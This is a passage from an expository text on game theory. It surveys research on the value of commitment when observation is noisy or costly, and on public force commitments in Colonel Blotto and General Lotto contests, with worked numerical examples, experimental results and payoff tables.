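The follower now has a reason to pay attention. A report of no expansion is equally likely to be false (the leader expanded and the report was wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.01) or true (the leader held back and the report was right, with probability 0.01 × 0.99). The follower is therefore indifferent between its two responses and willing to randomise. The leader is indifferent too, because holding back earns it more when the follower cuts back, but the follower then cuts back only about half as often as when the leader expands. The leader's expected payoff is 4.99, almost the full 5. With 10% noise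 it is 4.875, and Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as reports are accurate at least three quarters of the time.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, argued on these grounds that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They proved that, under certain regularity conditions, a noisy game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. They also proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria, which favours this one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found something similar with several leaders and followers. For almost all payoffs, at least one of the outcomes that players can reach by responding optimally at every stage of the game without noise is also close to an equilibrium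 outcome with small noise.

Players may not find a favourable equilibrium even if one exists. In the equilibrium without commitment, each player would lose by changing its strategy. In the favourable one, which is mixed, both are indifferent between the strategies they mix, so nothing pushes them towards the right odds. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) studied populations of players who gradually adopt whatever does well. Most of these learning processes can end without commitment, and many always do. In one class of models, players mostly switch to more successful strategies but occasionally pick one at random. The advantage of commitment then disappears in the long run if the population is larger than 1 divided by the error rate, or 100 players for a 1% error rate. The only process that always led to the Stackelberg outcome was one in which players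 continuously move towards the best response to everyone else's current behaviour, and Oechssler and Schlag thought the information this requires was somewhat unrealistic.

### A follower who isn't sure

Another reply is that real followers are rarely certain what the leader will do. Suppose 5% of leaders are unable to expand, perhaps because they lack the money, and the follower can't tell which ones. If all the others expand, a report of no expansion is about five times as likely to be true as false, so the follower believes it and doesn't cut back. A leader that can expand therefore expects a payoff of 4.98 if it does and 4.02 if it doesn't, so it expands, and neither side has to randomise.

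The equilibrium without commitment also still exists in this version, because if ordinary leaders never expand either, every report of an expansion must be false. But if a further 5% of leaders would expand in any case, reports of an expansion are also at least five times as likely to be true as false. The follower then does best to act on every report, whatever the ordinary leaders do, so the ordinary leaders' only sensible choice is to expand. This result requires only that the unusual leaders of each kind are more common than false reports.

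Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, analysed a leader with private information. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, say this information matters directly only to the leader. They report Maggi's result that with little noise, every equilibrium outcome is close to the Stackelberg outcome, except possibly over a range where different types of leader act alike. Mistakes by the leader can have the same effect. If a leader who means to expand accidentally fails to do so 2% of the time, and 1% of reports are wrong, a report of no expansion is about twice as likely to be true as false. Oechssler and Schlag credit a 1996 paper by Adolph with showing that such mistakes restore commitment.

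Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, objects to how the follower reasons in Bagwell's argument. A follower who expects an expansion, but gets a report that had only a 1% chance of following one, might reasonably doubt that expectation. Kim's weaker definition of equilibrium lets the follower believe anything after a sufficiently unlikely report. Under this definition, the leader can again have an advantage without randomisation, but an outcome in which it has none is also possible.

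Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer connect these results through the value of information. If the follower can disregard what it learns about the leader's move, the leader's commitment has value only if that information has value to the follower. A follower who is already certain of the leader's strategy learns nothing from a report. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that commitment should keep some value in most real settings, because followers usually have some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

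The risk that the follower misses an announcement is much less of a problem than the risk that it receives a garbled one, because a follower that has seen the leader's move can't dismiss it as a false report. Suppose the follower in Bagwell's game either sees the move perfectly or learns nothing, and the leader doesn't know which. Expanding raises the leader's payoff by 1 if the follower sees the move and lowers it by 1 if not, so the leader expands whenever the chance of being seen is above one half. In a similar game with other payoffs, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer found that the leader gets the outcome it wants if that chance is at least three quarters, and loses its advantage if it is below two thirds.

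### Followers who must pay to look

An opponent can often find out exactly what the announcer has done, but only with effort, such as reading the accounts or sending a scout. In 2004 Felix Várdy studied games in which the follower has to pay a small fee to see the leader's move. In a pure equilibrium the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it doesn't pay. The leader knows the follower won't look, so it acts as if both were moving at once and loses the advantage of moving first, however small the fee.

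A mixed equilibrium again restores the leader's whole advantage. Suppose that looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.05 in Bagwell's game, and that the leader holds back 5% of the time. A follower who doesn't look should cut back, since the leader has probably expanded. Looking would let the follower gain 1 in the 5% of cases when the leader has held back. That average gain of 0.05 exactly offsets the loss from looking, so the follower is willing to look half the time. The leader gets 5 if it expands. If it holds back, it gets 4 when the follower looks and 6 when the follower doesn't, which also averages 5.

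With a continuous choice of effort or output, this escape can disappear. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests in which players spend resources to improve their chances of winning. Whatever the leader expects the follower to do, it has exactly one best level of effort, so it can't credibly randomise. The follower can work out this level without paying to look, so it never looks, and the leader's commitment is worthless in every equilibrium. For example, the favourite who could scare off its rival by visibly spending 16 on a contract worth 48 would go back to spending 9 if the rival had to pay even a penny to check. Commitment remains worthless even if players can choose when to move and a rival can see for free that they have moved, but not how much they spent.

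The first mover benefits if the follower can see results instead of effort. Morgan and Várdy contrast a lobbying campaign, whose budget a rival can discover but whose effect stays unknown until the vote, with a long jump, where the next competitor sees the distance but not the effort. The distance depends partly on luck, so looking at it is useful even when everyone knows how hard the first athlete tried. If looking is easy enough, the second athlete looks, and the first keeps the full benefit of going first.

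Their later article, *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), extends the negative result to standard models of quantity and price competition and to the indirect commitments across markets that Bulow and his colleagues described. Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for instance if they choose better options more often than worse ones but not every time, which makes the leader unintentionally unpredictable.

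### What people do with imperfect reports

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction in 1998 on 120 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin, 40 in each of three treatments. The payoffs, in German marks, had the same structure as Bagwell's: a leader earned 4.80 if it expanded and the follower cut back, and 3.20 if neither did so. Students kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy treatments, the leader put its decision in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true decision or its opposite on the outside. The follower had to choose before opening the envelope. Another 22 people later played ten rounds with 10% noise.

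| Reports correct | Rounds | Leaders who expanded, first round | Leaders who expanded, last round | Leader expanded and follower cut back, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 75% | 70% | 69% |
| 99% | 5 | 65% | 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 5 | 35% | 70% | 47% |
| 90% | 10 | 27% | 82% | 61% |

Leaders in the noisy treatments learned to expand, contrary to Bagwell's pure equilibrium, in which they would not. With 10% noise, most leaders were cautious at first, which fits Bagwell's prediction, but within a few rounds most were expanding. With 1% noise, nearly all were expanding by the end, more than in the treatment with perfect reports. Huck and Müller suspected that students in the perfect-report treatment had grown bored with such a simple task and were varying their choices for fun.

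The followers seem to have made this possible by taking the reports as true, and the leaders noticed. In the noisy treatments, followers who got a report of an expansion cut back more than 92% of the time. In the last round, the leaders' choices were statistically compatible with the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, but the followers' choices fit it less well. Over all the noisy rounds, followers who got a report of no expansion cut back about one time in seven, while in the mixed equilibrium they would do so 49% of the time with 1% noise and 37.5% with 10%.

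Morgan and Várdy published a similar test of observation costs in 2004. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. Followers looked less often as the price rose, whereas in Várdy's mixed equilibrium the price affects how often the leader holds back, not how often the follower looks.

A follower can also try to remove the leader's advantage by refusing to look at the announcement. Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, studied a game in which two people each claim part of a sum of money and get nothing if the claims add up to too much. If the second player will see the first player's claim, the first can ask for nearly everything, because the second then does best to accept the remainder. The second player could commit in advance not to see the claim. This was the best strategy,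 but players discovered it only after many rounds.

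## Publicly committing forces to one battlefield

The firm in the niche market openly commits only part of its budget, then competes in secret with its rival for everything else. Chandan and colleagues modeled this in 2020 with a weaker announcer and a single public investment. Paarporn and colleagues extended the model in 2021 to stronger announcers and several public investments. In both models, the opponent sees the commitment perfectly.

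### Match or withdraw

In the first stage of the model, the announcer places some of its force on a battlefield of its choice, and can't move or add to that force later. In the second stage, the opponent either matches the force and wins the battlefield (ties go to the opponent), or withdraws and leaves the battlefield to the announcer. Chandan and colleagues call these responses calling and folding, as in poker. In the third stage, both players know what has happened so far and play an ordinary Lotto game for the other battlefields with their remaining forces.

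The Lotto formula is enough to work out the payoffs. Let L(x, y) be the share of the value that a player with budget x expects against a player with budget y. It is x/(2y) if x is the smaller budget, and 1 − y/(2x) if x is the larger. Let A be the announcer's budget, O the opponent's, and v the value of the chosen battlefield, out of a total of 1. An announcer who places a force p there gets

(1 − v) × L(A − p, O − p) if the opponent matches, and

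v + (1 − v) × L(A − p, O) if the opponent withdraws.

The opponent picks the response that leaves the announcer with less. Announcing helps if the announcer still gets more than L(A, O), the amount it gets by revealing nothing.

Suppose the announcer has 1.5 units and the opponent has 1.

| What the announcer places | Opponent's response | Announcer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.667 |
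| Just over 1 on a prize of 0.7 | Withdraws | 0.775 |
| Just over 1 on a prize of 0.5 | Withdraws | 0.625 |
| 0.5 on a prize of 0.7 | Matches | 0.225 |
| Just over 0.5 on a prize of 0.2 | Withdraws | 0.6 |

Only the first of these announcements helps. The opponent can't match a force greater than its whole budget, so the announcer wins the prize of 0.7. The announcer then has 0.5 units left against the opponent's 1, and expects to win a quarter of the remaining 0.3. In the second case, the same force wins the prize of 0.5 but leaves the announcer weaker in the contest for the other half of the total value, so it would have done better to stay silent.

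If the announcer places only 0.5 on the prize worth 0.7, the opponent matches it, because withdrawing would give the announcer 0.85. The announcer then has twice the opponent's remaining force, but only 0.3 is left to compete for. If the announcer instead places 0.5 on the prize worth 0.2, the opponent gives up that prize, because matching would take half its budget. But the announcer has then used a third of its own budget on a fifth of the total value, which leaves it slightly worse off than if it had stayed silent.

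### How valuable the prize has to be

Paarporn and colleagues consider an announcer who may commit only to battlefields whose combined value is within a given limit. Their main theorem gives the exact conditions under which there is at least one set of battlefield values for which announcing such a commitment helps. These conditions depend on r, the announcer's budget divided by the opponent's.

If r is below 1, no announcement ever pays. If r is between 1 and 2, an announcement can pay if and only if the limit is more than

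1 − 1/(r(3 − r))

of the total value. If r is 2 or more, the limit has to be more than 1/r of the total value. And whenever committing to a single battlefield pays, the announcer has placed more force there than the opponent's entire budget. (With exactly equal budgets the announcer can't do this, so the first threshold really applies only once the announcer is at least slightly ahead.)

For a single battlefield, its value v has to exceed the same threshold when the announcer commits forces that the opponent can't match. If the opponent's budget is 1 and the announcer's is r, the announcer does best to commit just over 1, because any more would be wasted. If r is below 2, the announcer is then the weaker side on the remaining battlefields and gets v + (1 − v)(r − 1)/2 in total. Staying silent would give it 1 − 1/(2r), so announcing is better exactly when v is more than 1 − 1/(r(3 − r)). If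 r is above 2, the announcer is still the stronger side on the remaining battlefields, and announcing is better when v is more than 1/r.

The harder part of the proof shows that committing a smaller force never benefits the announcer. If the prize is valuable, the opponent matches any force its budget allows. Placing more then helps the announcer by using up that budget. But even if the opponent has nothing left, it has won the prize, and the remaining prizes are worth less than the announcer would have got by staying silent. If the prize is less valuable, the opponent withdraws once the force reaches a certain level, so the announcer's best choice is exactly that level. Paarporn and colleagues proved that the payoff there is always below the payoff from silence. For the least valuable prizes, the loss is v/(2r), which explains why the announcer lost 0.2/3, or 0.067, on the prize of 0.2.

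The threshold rises and then falls as the announcer gets stronger. It is about 0.52 when r is 1.1, peaks at 5/9 (about 0.556) when r is 1.5, and falls back to 0.5 when r is 2, then to 1/3 when r is 3 and 1/4 when r is 4.

The peak comes from the diminishing value of extra force. If the announcer stays silent, extra budget raises its payoff at a rate of 1/(2r²), which is high when the two sides are nearly equal and drops quickly as the announcer pulls ahead. Once the announcer has committed force to the prize, its payoff rises at a constant rate of (1 − v)/2, because it is competing as the weaker side for what remains. Near equality, extra budget therefore raises the payoff from silence more than the payoff from announcing, so the prize must be more valuable for announcing to be worthwhile. At r = 1.5 and v = 5/9, both rates are 2/9. Beyond that point, extra budget raises the payoff from announcing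 more.

As a result, a limit on public commitments can affect moderately strong announcers most. If the announcer may commit to no more than 55% of the total value, it can't gain when its budget is between 4/3 and 5/3 of its opponent's, but it can gain with a smaller or larger advantage.

### One large prize or several small ones

Announcing a force on several battlefields gives the opponent more ways to respond. Suppose the budgets are again 1.5 and 1, but the prize of 0.7 is divided into two prizes of 0.35, and the announcer places just over 0.5 on each. The opponent can't match both, but it can match one and withdraw from the other. It then has 0.5 left, about the same as the announcer, so the players split the remaining 0.3 in prize value equally. Each ends up with 0.5, whereas the announcer got 0.775 by placing the same force on a single prize of 0.7.

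Paarporn and colleagues proved more generally that an announcer who commits forces to several battlefields could do at least as well by committing to a single battlefield of the same combined value, if one existed. This is why the theorem only has to cover one battlefield at a time. They also drew 500 random sets of values for three battlefields at each of a range of limits, with budgets of 1.5 and 1. On average, committing to one large battlefield gave a considerably higher payoff than committing to two smaller ones with the same total value.

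In practice, however, an announcer cannot change the battlefields. If there are three, each worth a third of the total, an announcer with more than three times the opponent's budget can place more than that whole budget on each one and win everything, which it could not do by committing to a single battlefield.

### Why a weaker announcer loses

An announcer with 0.5 units of forces against an opponent's 1 expects to win 0.25 if it stays silent. Suppose it publicly commits 0.25 units to a prize worth 0.2. If the opponent gives up that prize, the announcer expects 0.3 in total. If the opponent matches the commitment, the announcer has 0.25 units left against 0.75 and expects a sixth of the remaining 0.8, or 0.133. The opponent therefore matches, and the announcer does worse than if it had stayed silent.

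A match always hurts the weaker side, because both players spend the same amount and that amount is a larger share of the smaller budget. Here the announcer began with half as much as its opponent and ended with a third as much, and it also lost the prize.

The opponent withdraws only when the prize is worth very little. With these budgets, the formulas in Chandan and colleagues' proof put the limit at about 0.041. For a prize worth 0.04, the opponent withdraws if the announcer places between 0.25 and 0.333. It matches a smaller commitment because it can easily spare the forces, and a larger one because the announcer then has too little left to compete for anything else. The smallest commitment that makes the opponent withdraw therefore uses half the announcer's budget and wins 4% of the value. With 0.25 left against the opponent's 1, the announcer expects to win an eighth of the other 0.96,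 for a total of 0.16.

Chandan and colleagues proved the general result by working through both of the opponent's responses. When the opponent withdraws, the announcer's payoff falls with every extra unit it has placed, so they only had to check the smallest force that makes the opponent withdraw, and committing that force never benefits the announcer. Paarporn and colleagues found a shorter argument. An opponent who matches a weaker announcer always gets more than if the announcer had stayed silent. The opponent withdraws only if it gets even more by doing so, so the announcer does worse by announcing in either case.

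### What the rule takes from the opponent

The minimax theorem rules out a gain from announcing a plan only if the opponent keeps all its options. Chandan and colleagues point out that they couldn't use the theorem for their model, because an announcement in it also restricts the opponent to matching the forces committed to the chosen battlefield or withdrawing from it.

Matching and withdrawing are the only sensible amounts to send against a known force, so the restriction may look harmless. But an opponent in an ordinary Lotto game can also choose between them at random, keep its choice secret until the end, and sometimes send more than its average budget. In the match-or-withdraw model, it has to give one definite response in public before the rest of the game, and its budget becomes a hard limit on what it can match. (Paarporn and colleagues leave the case of a secret response to future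 research.)

The hard limit matters most, because announcing a force on a single battlefield helps only if that force exceeds the opponent's budget. In the earlier example, the announcer places just over 1 of its 1.5 units on the prize worth 0.7. If that force is 1.01, an opponent with ordinary Lotto options can send slightly more than 1.01 units 99% of the time and nothing the rest of the time. Its average is still 1, and it wins the prize almost every time. This uses up its budget, so the announcer wins everything else, which is worth only 0.3.

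If the opponent keeps all its options, revealing the commitment lowers the announcer's payoff from 0.667 to about 0.3. Restricting the opponent to matching or withdrawing then raises it to 0.775. The restriction offsets the loss from revealing the commitment and accounts for all of the net gain.

Limiting a player to one battlefield at a time can help its opponent even when nobody announces anything. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) studies a Lotto game in which one player has this limit and the other can divide its force. The unrestricted player can always guarantee at least the payoff it would get in the ordinary Lotto game. In one example, with three battlefields and equal budgets, it gets 0.7 instead of 0.5.

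The restrictions on the opponent favour the announcer, so the finding that a weaker announcer still can't gain is more convincing.

### Budgets that are hard limits

Many real opponents can't exceed their budgets, even occasionally. A firm with no access to credit can't build a plant that costs more than it has, so it may be reasonable to assume that it can't match an investment larger than its budget. Hard limits would also make this a Blotto game, so the Lotto payoff of 0.667 would be the wrong figure to compare with. The stronger side can do better in a Blotto game because, as Paarporn and Marden note in their survey, the weaker side loses the flexibility of the looser Lotto budget.

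The difference is clearest with a single battlefield. With hard budgets, a player with 1.5 units can always beat an opponent who never sends more than 1. In a Lotto game, the same opponent still wins a third of the time. In the theorem, an announcement therefore raises the stronger player's payoff from 0.667 to 1, which is what that player would get under hard budgets without announcing anything.

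The same is true of the prize of 0.7. With hard budgets, the stronger player can secretly put just over 1 unit on it, which the opponent can't beat, and so secure at least 0.7. It can then divide its remaining half unit as well as possible, exactly as it would after an announcement, so it can guarantee whatever the announcement would have given it. This argument applies to every force larger than the opponent's budget, and those are the only single-battlefield announcements that help in the theorem.

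Secrecy can even do better. Suppose the remaining 0.3 is a single prize. An announcer who has openly placed just over 1 unit on the larger prize will lose the smaller one, because the opponent can send everything there. It gets 0.7. A silent player can choose at random among three divisions:

| On the prize of 0.7 | On the prize of 0.3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 1.01 | 11% |
| 0.98 | 0.52 | 27% |
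| 1.47 | 0.03 | 62% |

However the opponent divides its 1 unit, the player wins both prizes with at least one of these divisions and averages at least 0.73. For example, if the opponent puts everything on the smaller prize, the player wins both prizes with the first division and only the larger one with the other two. An opponent who has seen the player put just over 1 unit on the larger prize can rule out the first two divisions.

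If the remaining 0.3 consists of many small prizes, the opponent can't win them all so easily. With ten equal prizes, the player with half a unit left expects to win a quarter of their total value, as in the Lotto game. Here are the announcer's payoffs under each set of rules.

| Rules | Silent | Just over 1 openly placed on the prize of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lotto, with all options open to the opponent | 0.667 | About 0.3 |
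| Lotto, with match or withdraw after an announcement | 0.667 | 0.775 |
| Hard budgets, one other prize | At least 0.73 | 0.7 |
| Hard budgets, ten other equal prizes | At least 0.775 | 0.775 |

The announcement helps only in the second row, where the opponent's budget can be met on average if the announcer stays silent but is a hard limit if it announces its plan. Paarporn and colleagues present their result as evidence that revealing intentions can help in a contest over a fixed prize. In this example, however, revealing the plan doesn't help under either kind of budget if the players keep the same kind throughout. The theorem is still useful for contests in which a public commitment changes what the opponent can do, for instance because it prompts a regulator to ask the rival to decide openly whether it will bid for a licence. The announcer would then gain from triggering that procedure,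 and would need to know how valuable the prize must be for the announcement to help.

### Forces the opponent may still contest

In another group of models, the opponent keeps its options. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (Vu and Loiseau, 2021) introduced Blotto and Lotto games in which one player already has forces on some battlefields when the contest begins. It took these forces as given, whereas *Strategic investments in multi-stage General Lotto games* (Chandan, Paarporn and colleagues, 2022) let the announcer choose where to put them.

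The announcer has two kinds of force. It places the first kind permanently, in view of the opponent. Both players then divide their remaining forces at the same time, under the usual Lotto rules. The announcer can reinforce the positions it has revealed, so to win a battlefield the opponent has to beat the announcer's open and hidden forces there combined.

Chandan and colleagues found that the announcer should divide its open forces in proportion to the value of the battlefields. Let P be the total it places openly, R the amount it holds back, and O the opponent's budget. If P is at least as large as O, or if R is large enough, the announcer gets

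1 − (O/(2R)) × ((R + s)/(P + R + s))², where s = √(R(R + 2P)).

If P is smaller than O, R is "large enough" when it is at least 2(O − P)²/(P + 2(O − P)). Below that level, the announcer gets R/(2(O − P)), the same as in an ordinary Lotto game against an opponent whose budget was smaller by P.

With 1.5 units against 1, the announcer gets 0.667 if it holds everything back, only slightly less (0.657) if it places 0.5 openly, and 0.618 if it places 1 openly. If it places everything openly, its payoff falls to 0.333, because the opponent can choose which battlefields to beat and commit exactly enough to each. *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2023) added this last case.

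These figures assume that the announcer spreads its open forces in the best way. If it instead puts the whole 1 unit on the prize worth 0.7, as in the match-or-withdraw example, it gets about 0.585 under the equations from Vu and Loiseau's model. That is well below the 0.775 it gets when the opponent must match or withdraw, but well above the 0.3 it gets when the opponent is free to respond and the announcer can't reinforce the prize. The half unit in reserve is worth more when it could go to any prize, because the opponent can no longer reliably win the large prize by sending just enough to beat the visible force.

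A weaker announcer loses a larger share of its payoff. With 0.5 units against 1, it expects 0.25 if it holds everything back and 0.167 if it places half its force openly. The open force reduces the opponent's effective budget from 1 to 0.75, but it also halves the announcer's own reserve.

Chandan and colleagues also compared an entirely open force with an entirely hidden one. A player needs at least twice as many open units as hidden ones to do equally well. Against an opponent with 1 unit, it needs 3 open units to match the payoff from 1.5 hidden ones, and 1.33 open units, or 2.67 times as many, to match the payoff from 0.5 hidden ones. The ratio grows without limit as the hidden force gets smaller, because a player with only open units gets nothing until it has more than its opponent's whole budget. Until then, the opponent can outbid it everywhere.

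Chandan and colleagues say open forces are weak because the announcer can't randomise them and the opponent knows where they are. In their survey, Paarporn and Marden find that, for a fixed total budget, the announcer's payoff falls steadily as the open share rises. They also attribute this decline to the placement being public.

Open forces can still be worth buying if they are cheap enough. Suppose the announcer can afford 4/3 hidden units, the opponent has 1 unit, and an open unit costs 42.3% as much as a hidden one. The announcer's payoff is 0.625 if it buys only hidden units, but 0.75 if it buys about 2.31 open units and 0.36 hidden ones. Fixed defences on a computer network may be an example, because attackers often know what standard antivirus software can do but the defender can install it widely at little cost. The announcer gains because its money buys more force, and it would gain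 more if it could hide that force at the same price.

An announcer with the larger budget should buy some open units whenever they cost less than hidden ones. A weaker announcer needs a bigger discount. If it can afford only half as many hidden units as the opponent has, it should buy open units only when they cost less than half as much as hidden ones. Even then, it should save some money for hidden units, because buying only open ones is never best in this model.

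The opponent may also be able to place forces openly in reply. Paarporn and colleagues studied this in 2023 for a single battlefield, where each side has a fixed amount of money and can buy open units more cheaply than hidden ones. The announcer buys its open units first, and the opponent sees them before buying its own. If the opponent could afford more open units than the announcer, the announcer does best to buy none, and the opponent then buys some. If the opponent is weak enough, it doesn't respond with open units, and the announcer can buy as if no reply were possible. Between these two cases, the announcer sometimes has to choose an amount that makes replying and not replying equally good for the opponent.

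The announcer can also reveal its entire allocation while the opponent remains free to respond on every battlefield. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, studied this under the softer rule, which divides each battlefield in proportion to the forces there. If the players agree on what each battlefield is worth, revealing the plan still makes no difference. When they disagree, Liu and colleagues found cases in which a public commitment raises the announcer's payoff, and sometimes also the opponent's.

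## When the two sides value the prizes differently

If two players value every prize alike, an announcement can help one of them only at the other's expense. But competitors often value prizes differently. An electoral district, a market segment or a technology may be worth more to one competitor than to another, as Bichler and Ghosh (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*.

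Suppose two brewers compete for two regions. The announcer values the north at 0.9 and the south at 0.1, and the opponent values them the other way round. Together they get 1.8 if each wins the region it prefers, but 0.2 if each wins the other region. If both valued the regions the same way, the total would always be 1.

Suppose the announcer has 0.8 units of force and the opponent has 1, under the match-or-withdraw rule. The announcer publicly places 0.314 units in the north, which is worth only 0.1 to the opponent. Matching would take force away from the south and reduce the opponent's chance of winning there from 76% to 65%. That is an expected loss of 0.1, equal to the value of the north, so if the announcer places slightly more force in the north, the opponent prefers to withdraw. If both sides valued the north at 0.9, the opponent would match the 0.314 units at once, and the announcer's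 expected payoff would be about 0.035.

### Three equilibria

To judge whether the announcement helps, we need to know what the announcer would get by staying silent. This game is not constant-sum, so the payoff can differ between equilibria. Paarporn and colleagues proved that it has either one equilibrium or three, depending on the budgets and valuations. Here it has three, and their formulas give these average forces and payoffs:

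| Equilibrium | Announcer's force, north and south | Opponent's force, north and south | Announcer's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the announcer | 0.18 and 0.62 | 0.004 and 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.620 |
| Middle | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.874 | 0.830 |
| Worst for the announcer | 0.80 and 0.001 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.951 |

In the worst equilibrium, the opponent sends nine tenths of its force to the north, the region it hardly values. The announcer needs almost all of its force in the north and rarely sends any south, so the opponent can hold the south with 0.1 units. Unused force is worth nothing in this game, so the opponent sends the rest north. The announcer's payoff is 0.4, exactly what the Lotto formula gives a player with 0.8 units against an opponent with 1 when both value the prizes alike.

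In the best equilibrium, the announcer instead sends most of its force south, to the prize the opponent prefers, and the opponent must use nearly everything it has to defend it. The opponent then contests the north only about 2% of the time, so the announcer can hold the north with 0.18 units.

Each of these patterns is stable if both players expect it, and the rules of the game don't favour any of them. An announcer who stays silent could therefore get 0.922 or less than half that.

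### Commitment as insurance

By committing 0.314 units to the north, the announcer makes the opponent withdraw and gets the region's full 0.9. It also has 0.486 units left to compete for the south, which brings its expected payoff to 0.924. (At exactly this amount the opponent is indifferent, and Paarporn and colleagues assume that it withdraws.)

This is only 0.002 more than the announcer's best equilibrium payoff, but it is 0.05 more than the middle one and more than twice the worst. Announcing therefore mostly protects against ending up in a worse equilibrium. An announcer that considered the three equilibria equally likely would expect a payoff of 0.732 from staying silent, while one that was sure of the best equilibrium would gain almost nothing by announcing. In a series of examples, Paarporn and colleagues found that commitment improved on the middle equilibrium by up to 20%, but usually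 improved on the best one by no more than about 1%.

After the commitment, the opponent gets 0.681, which is less than it gets in the announcer's middle and worst equilibria but more than the 0.620 it gets in the announcer's best one. If both players had expected that best equilibrium, both would gain from the announcement.

The announcer's payoff depends heavily on the size of the commitment. If the announcer places only 0.30 units in the north, the opponent matches them and the announcer's payoff drops to 0.036. Placing 0.35 is safer and still yields 0.9225, but gives up nearly all of the advantage over the best equilibrium. Above about 0.709 units, the opponent matches again, because the announcer has so little left for the south that the opponent can spare the force.

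The announcer also has to choose the right region. Paarporn and colleagues proved that a weaker announcer who commits force to the prize it values less always does worse than it would in its worst equilibrium. The opponent wants that prize, so it matches any such commitment. In the example, the announcer would get less than 0.36.

### When commitment beats silence

Let α be the value each player puts on the prize it likes less, so that it values the other at 1 − α, and let r be the announcer's budget divided by the opponent's. The two main results use the threshold

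T = √(8α/(1 − α)) − 2α/(1 − α).

A weaker announcer cannot make the opponent withdraw by committing to its favourite prize unless r is at least T. With α = 0.1, T is about 0.72, so the announcer with 0.8 units against the opponent's 1 has enough.

Theorem 3.1 of Paarporn and colleagues covers games with three equilibria. If r is between T and 1, or above 1, the announcer can make a commitment that guarantees it more than its middle equilibrium payoff. The proof shows that the middle equilibrium then always gives the announcer less than 1 − α, the value of its favourite prize. A commitment that makes the opponent withdraw gives it more than 1 − α, because the announcer wins its favourite outright and still has some chance of winning the other prize.

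A stronger announcer can also make the opponent leave a battlefield without committing more than the opponent's whole budget there, which it would have to do if both sides valued the prizes the same way. With α = 0.1 and 1.2 units against the opponent's 1, the announcer needs to place only about 0.22 units in the north to make the opponent leave.

Theorem 3.2 covers games with a single equilibrium, so the announcer has no worse equilibrium to avoid. If r is at least T but below both 1 and √((1 − α)/(3α)), a weaker announcer can get a higher payoff by committing than it gets in equilibrium. For example, suppose α is 0.25, the announcer's budget is 0.98 and the opponent's is 1. The announcer gets 0.583 in equilibrium, but 0.783 if it commits about 0.717 units to its favourite prize. The opponent's payoff falls from 0.734 to 0.652.

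That is a large gain, but the players have to disagree strongly about the prizes and have almost equal budgets. At α = 0.25 the announcer needs at least 96.6% of the opponent's budget, and the theorem doesn't apply once α is above about 0.26.

These gains also depend on the match-or-withdraw rule. Suppose the opponent can instead decide at random, and in secret, whether to contest the north. In the game with 0.8 units against 1, the opponent then never leaves the north entirely alone. The announcer does best by placing about 0.46 units there. The opponent outbids this about 35% of the time, and the announcer gets about 0.605. Announcing still protects it from the equilibrium where it gets 0.400, but it would get more in either of the other two equilibria. In the example with a single equilibrium, the announcer would get at most about 0.325 by committing to the favourite, well below the 0.583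 it gets by staying silent.

### When spending buys a share

Liu and colleagues instead let the follower respond however it likes. In their lottery version of the Blotto game, the players share each prize in proportion to the forces they commit to it. Neither player can exceed its budget, and the leader reveals its full allocation.

Liu and colleagues describe the follower's response as water-filling, because it resembles water running into the lowest part of an uneven basin before it spreads. If the leader has x units on a battlefield and the follower has y, a little more force there raises the follower's payoff at a rate of

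v × x / (x + y)²,

where v is the battlefield's value to the follower. The rate starts at v/x and falls as the follower adds force. The follower therefore begins where v/x is highest. Once the rate there has dropped to the starting rate of another battlefield, it spends on both and keeps their rates equal, and it continues like this until its budget runs out. It may never reach some battlefields, and the leader then takes those whole.

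For example, suppose the leader values the north at 5 and the south at 1, while the follower values them at 0.5 and 1. The leader has 0.5 units and places 0.364 in the north and 0.136 in the south. The follower, with 1 unit, starts in the south, where its payoff initially rises at a rate of about 7.4 per unit, compared with 1.4 in the north. After it has placed about 0.18 units there, the two rates are equal, and it divides the rest between the regions. It ends up with 0.441 in the north and 0.559 in the south.

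### Why relative values matter

The leader gains nothing from commitment in this game if the ratio of the leader's value to the follower's is the same on every battlefield. If, for example, the leader values two battlefields at 5 and 1 and the follower values them at 10 and 2, both care five times as much about the first as about the second. Halving the follower's payoffs would make the game constant-sum without changing either player's choices, and commitment can't help in a constant-sum game. Revealing the plan does no harm either, because neither player randomises in equilibrium.

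If the ratios differ, commitment nearly always helps the leader. Liu and colleagues proved that the only exception is when the ratio takes exactly two values and the players' budgets are in one particular proportion. In that case, the leader's best commitment is the same as its equilibrium division.

### A weak leader and a strong one

Liu and colleagues worked through the game with two regions, worth 5 and 1 to the leader and 0.5 and 1 to the follower. The follower has 1 unit, and the leader has either 0.5 or 2.

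| Leader's budget | Order of play | Leader's force, north and south | Follower's force, north and south | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Simultaneous | 0.475 and 0.025 | 0.660 and 0.340 | 2.161 | 1.223 |
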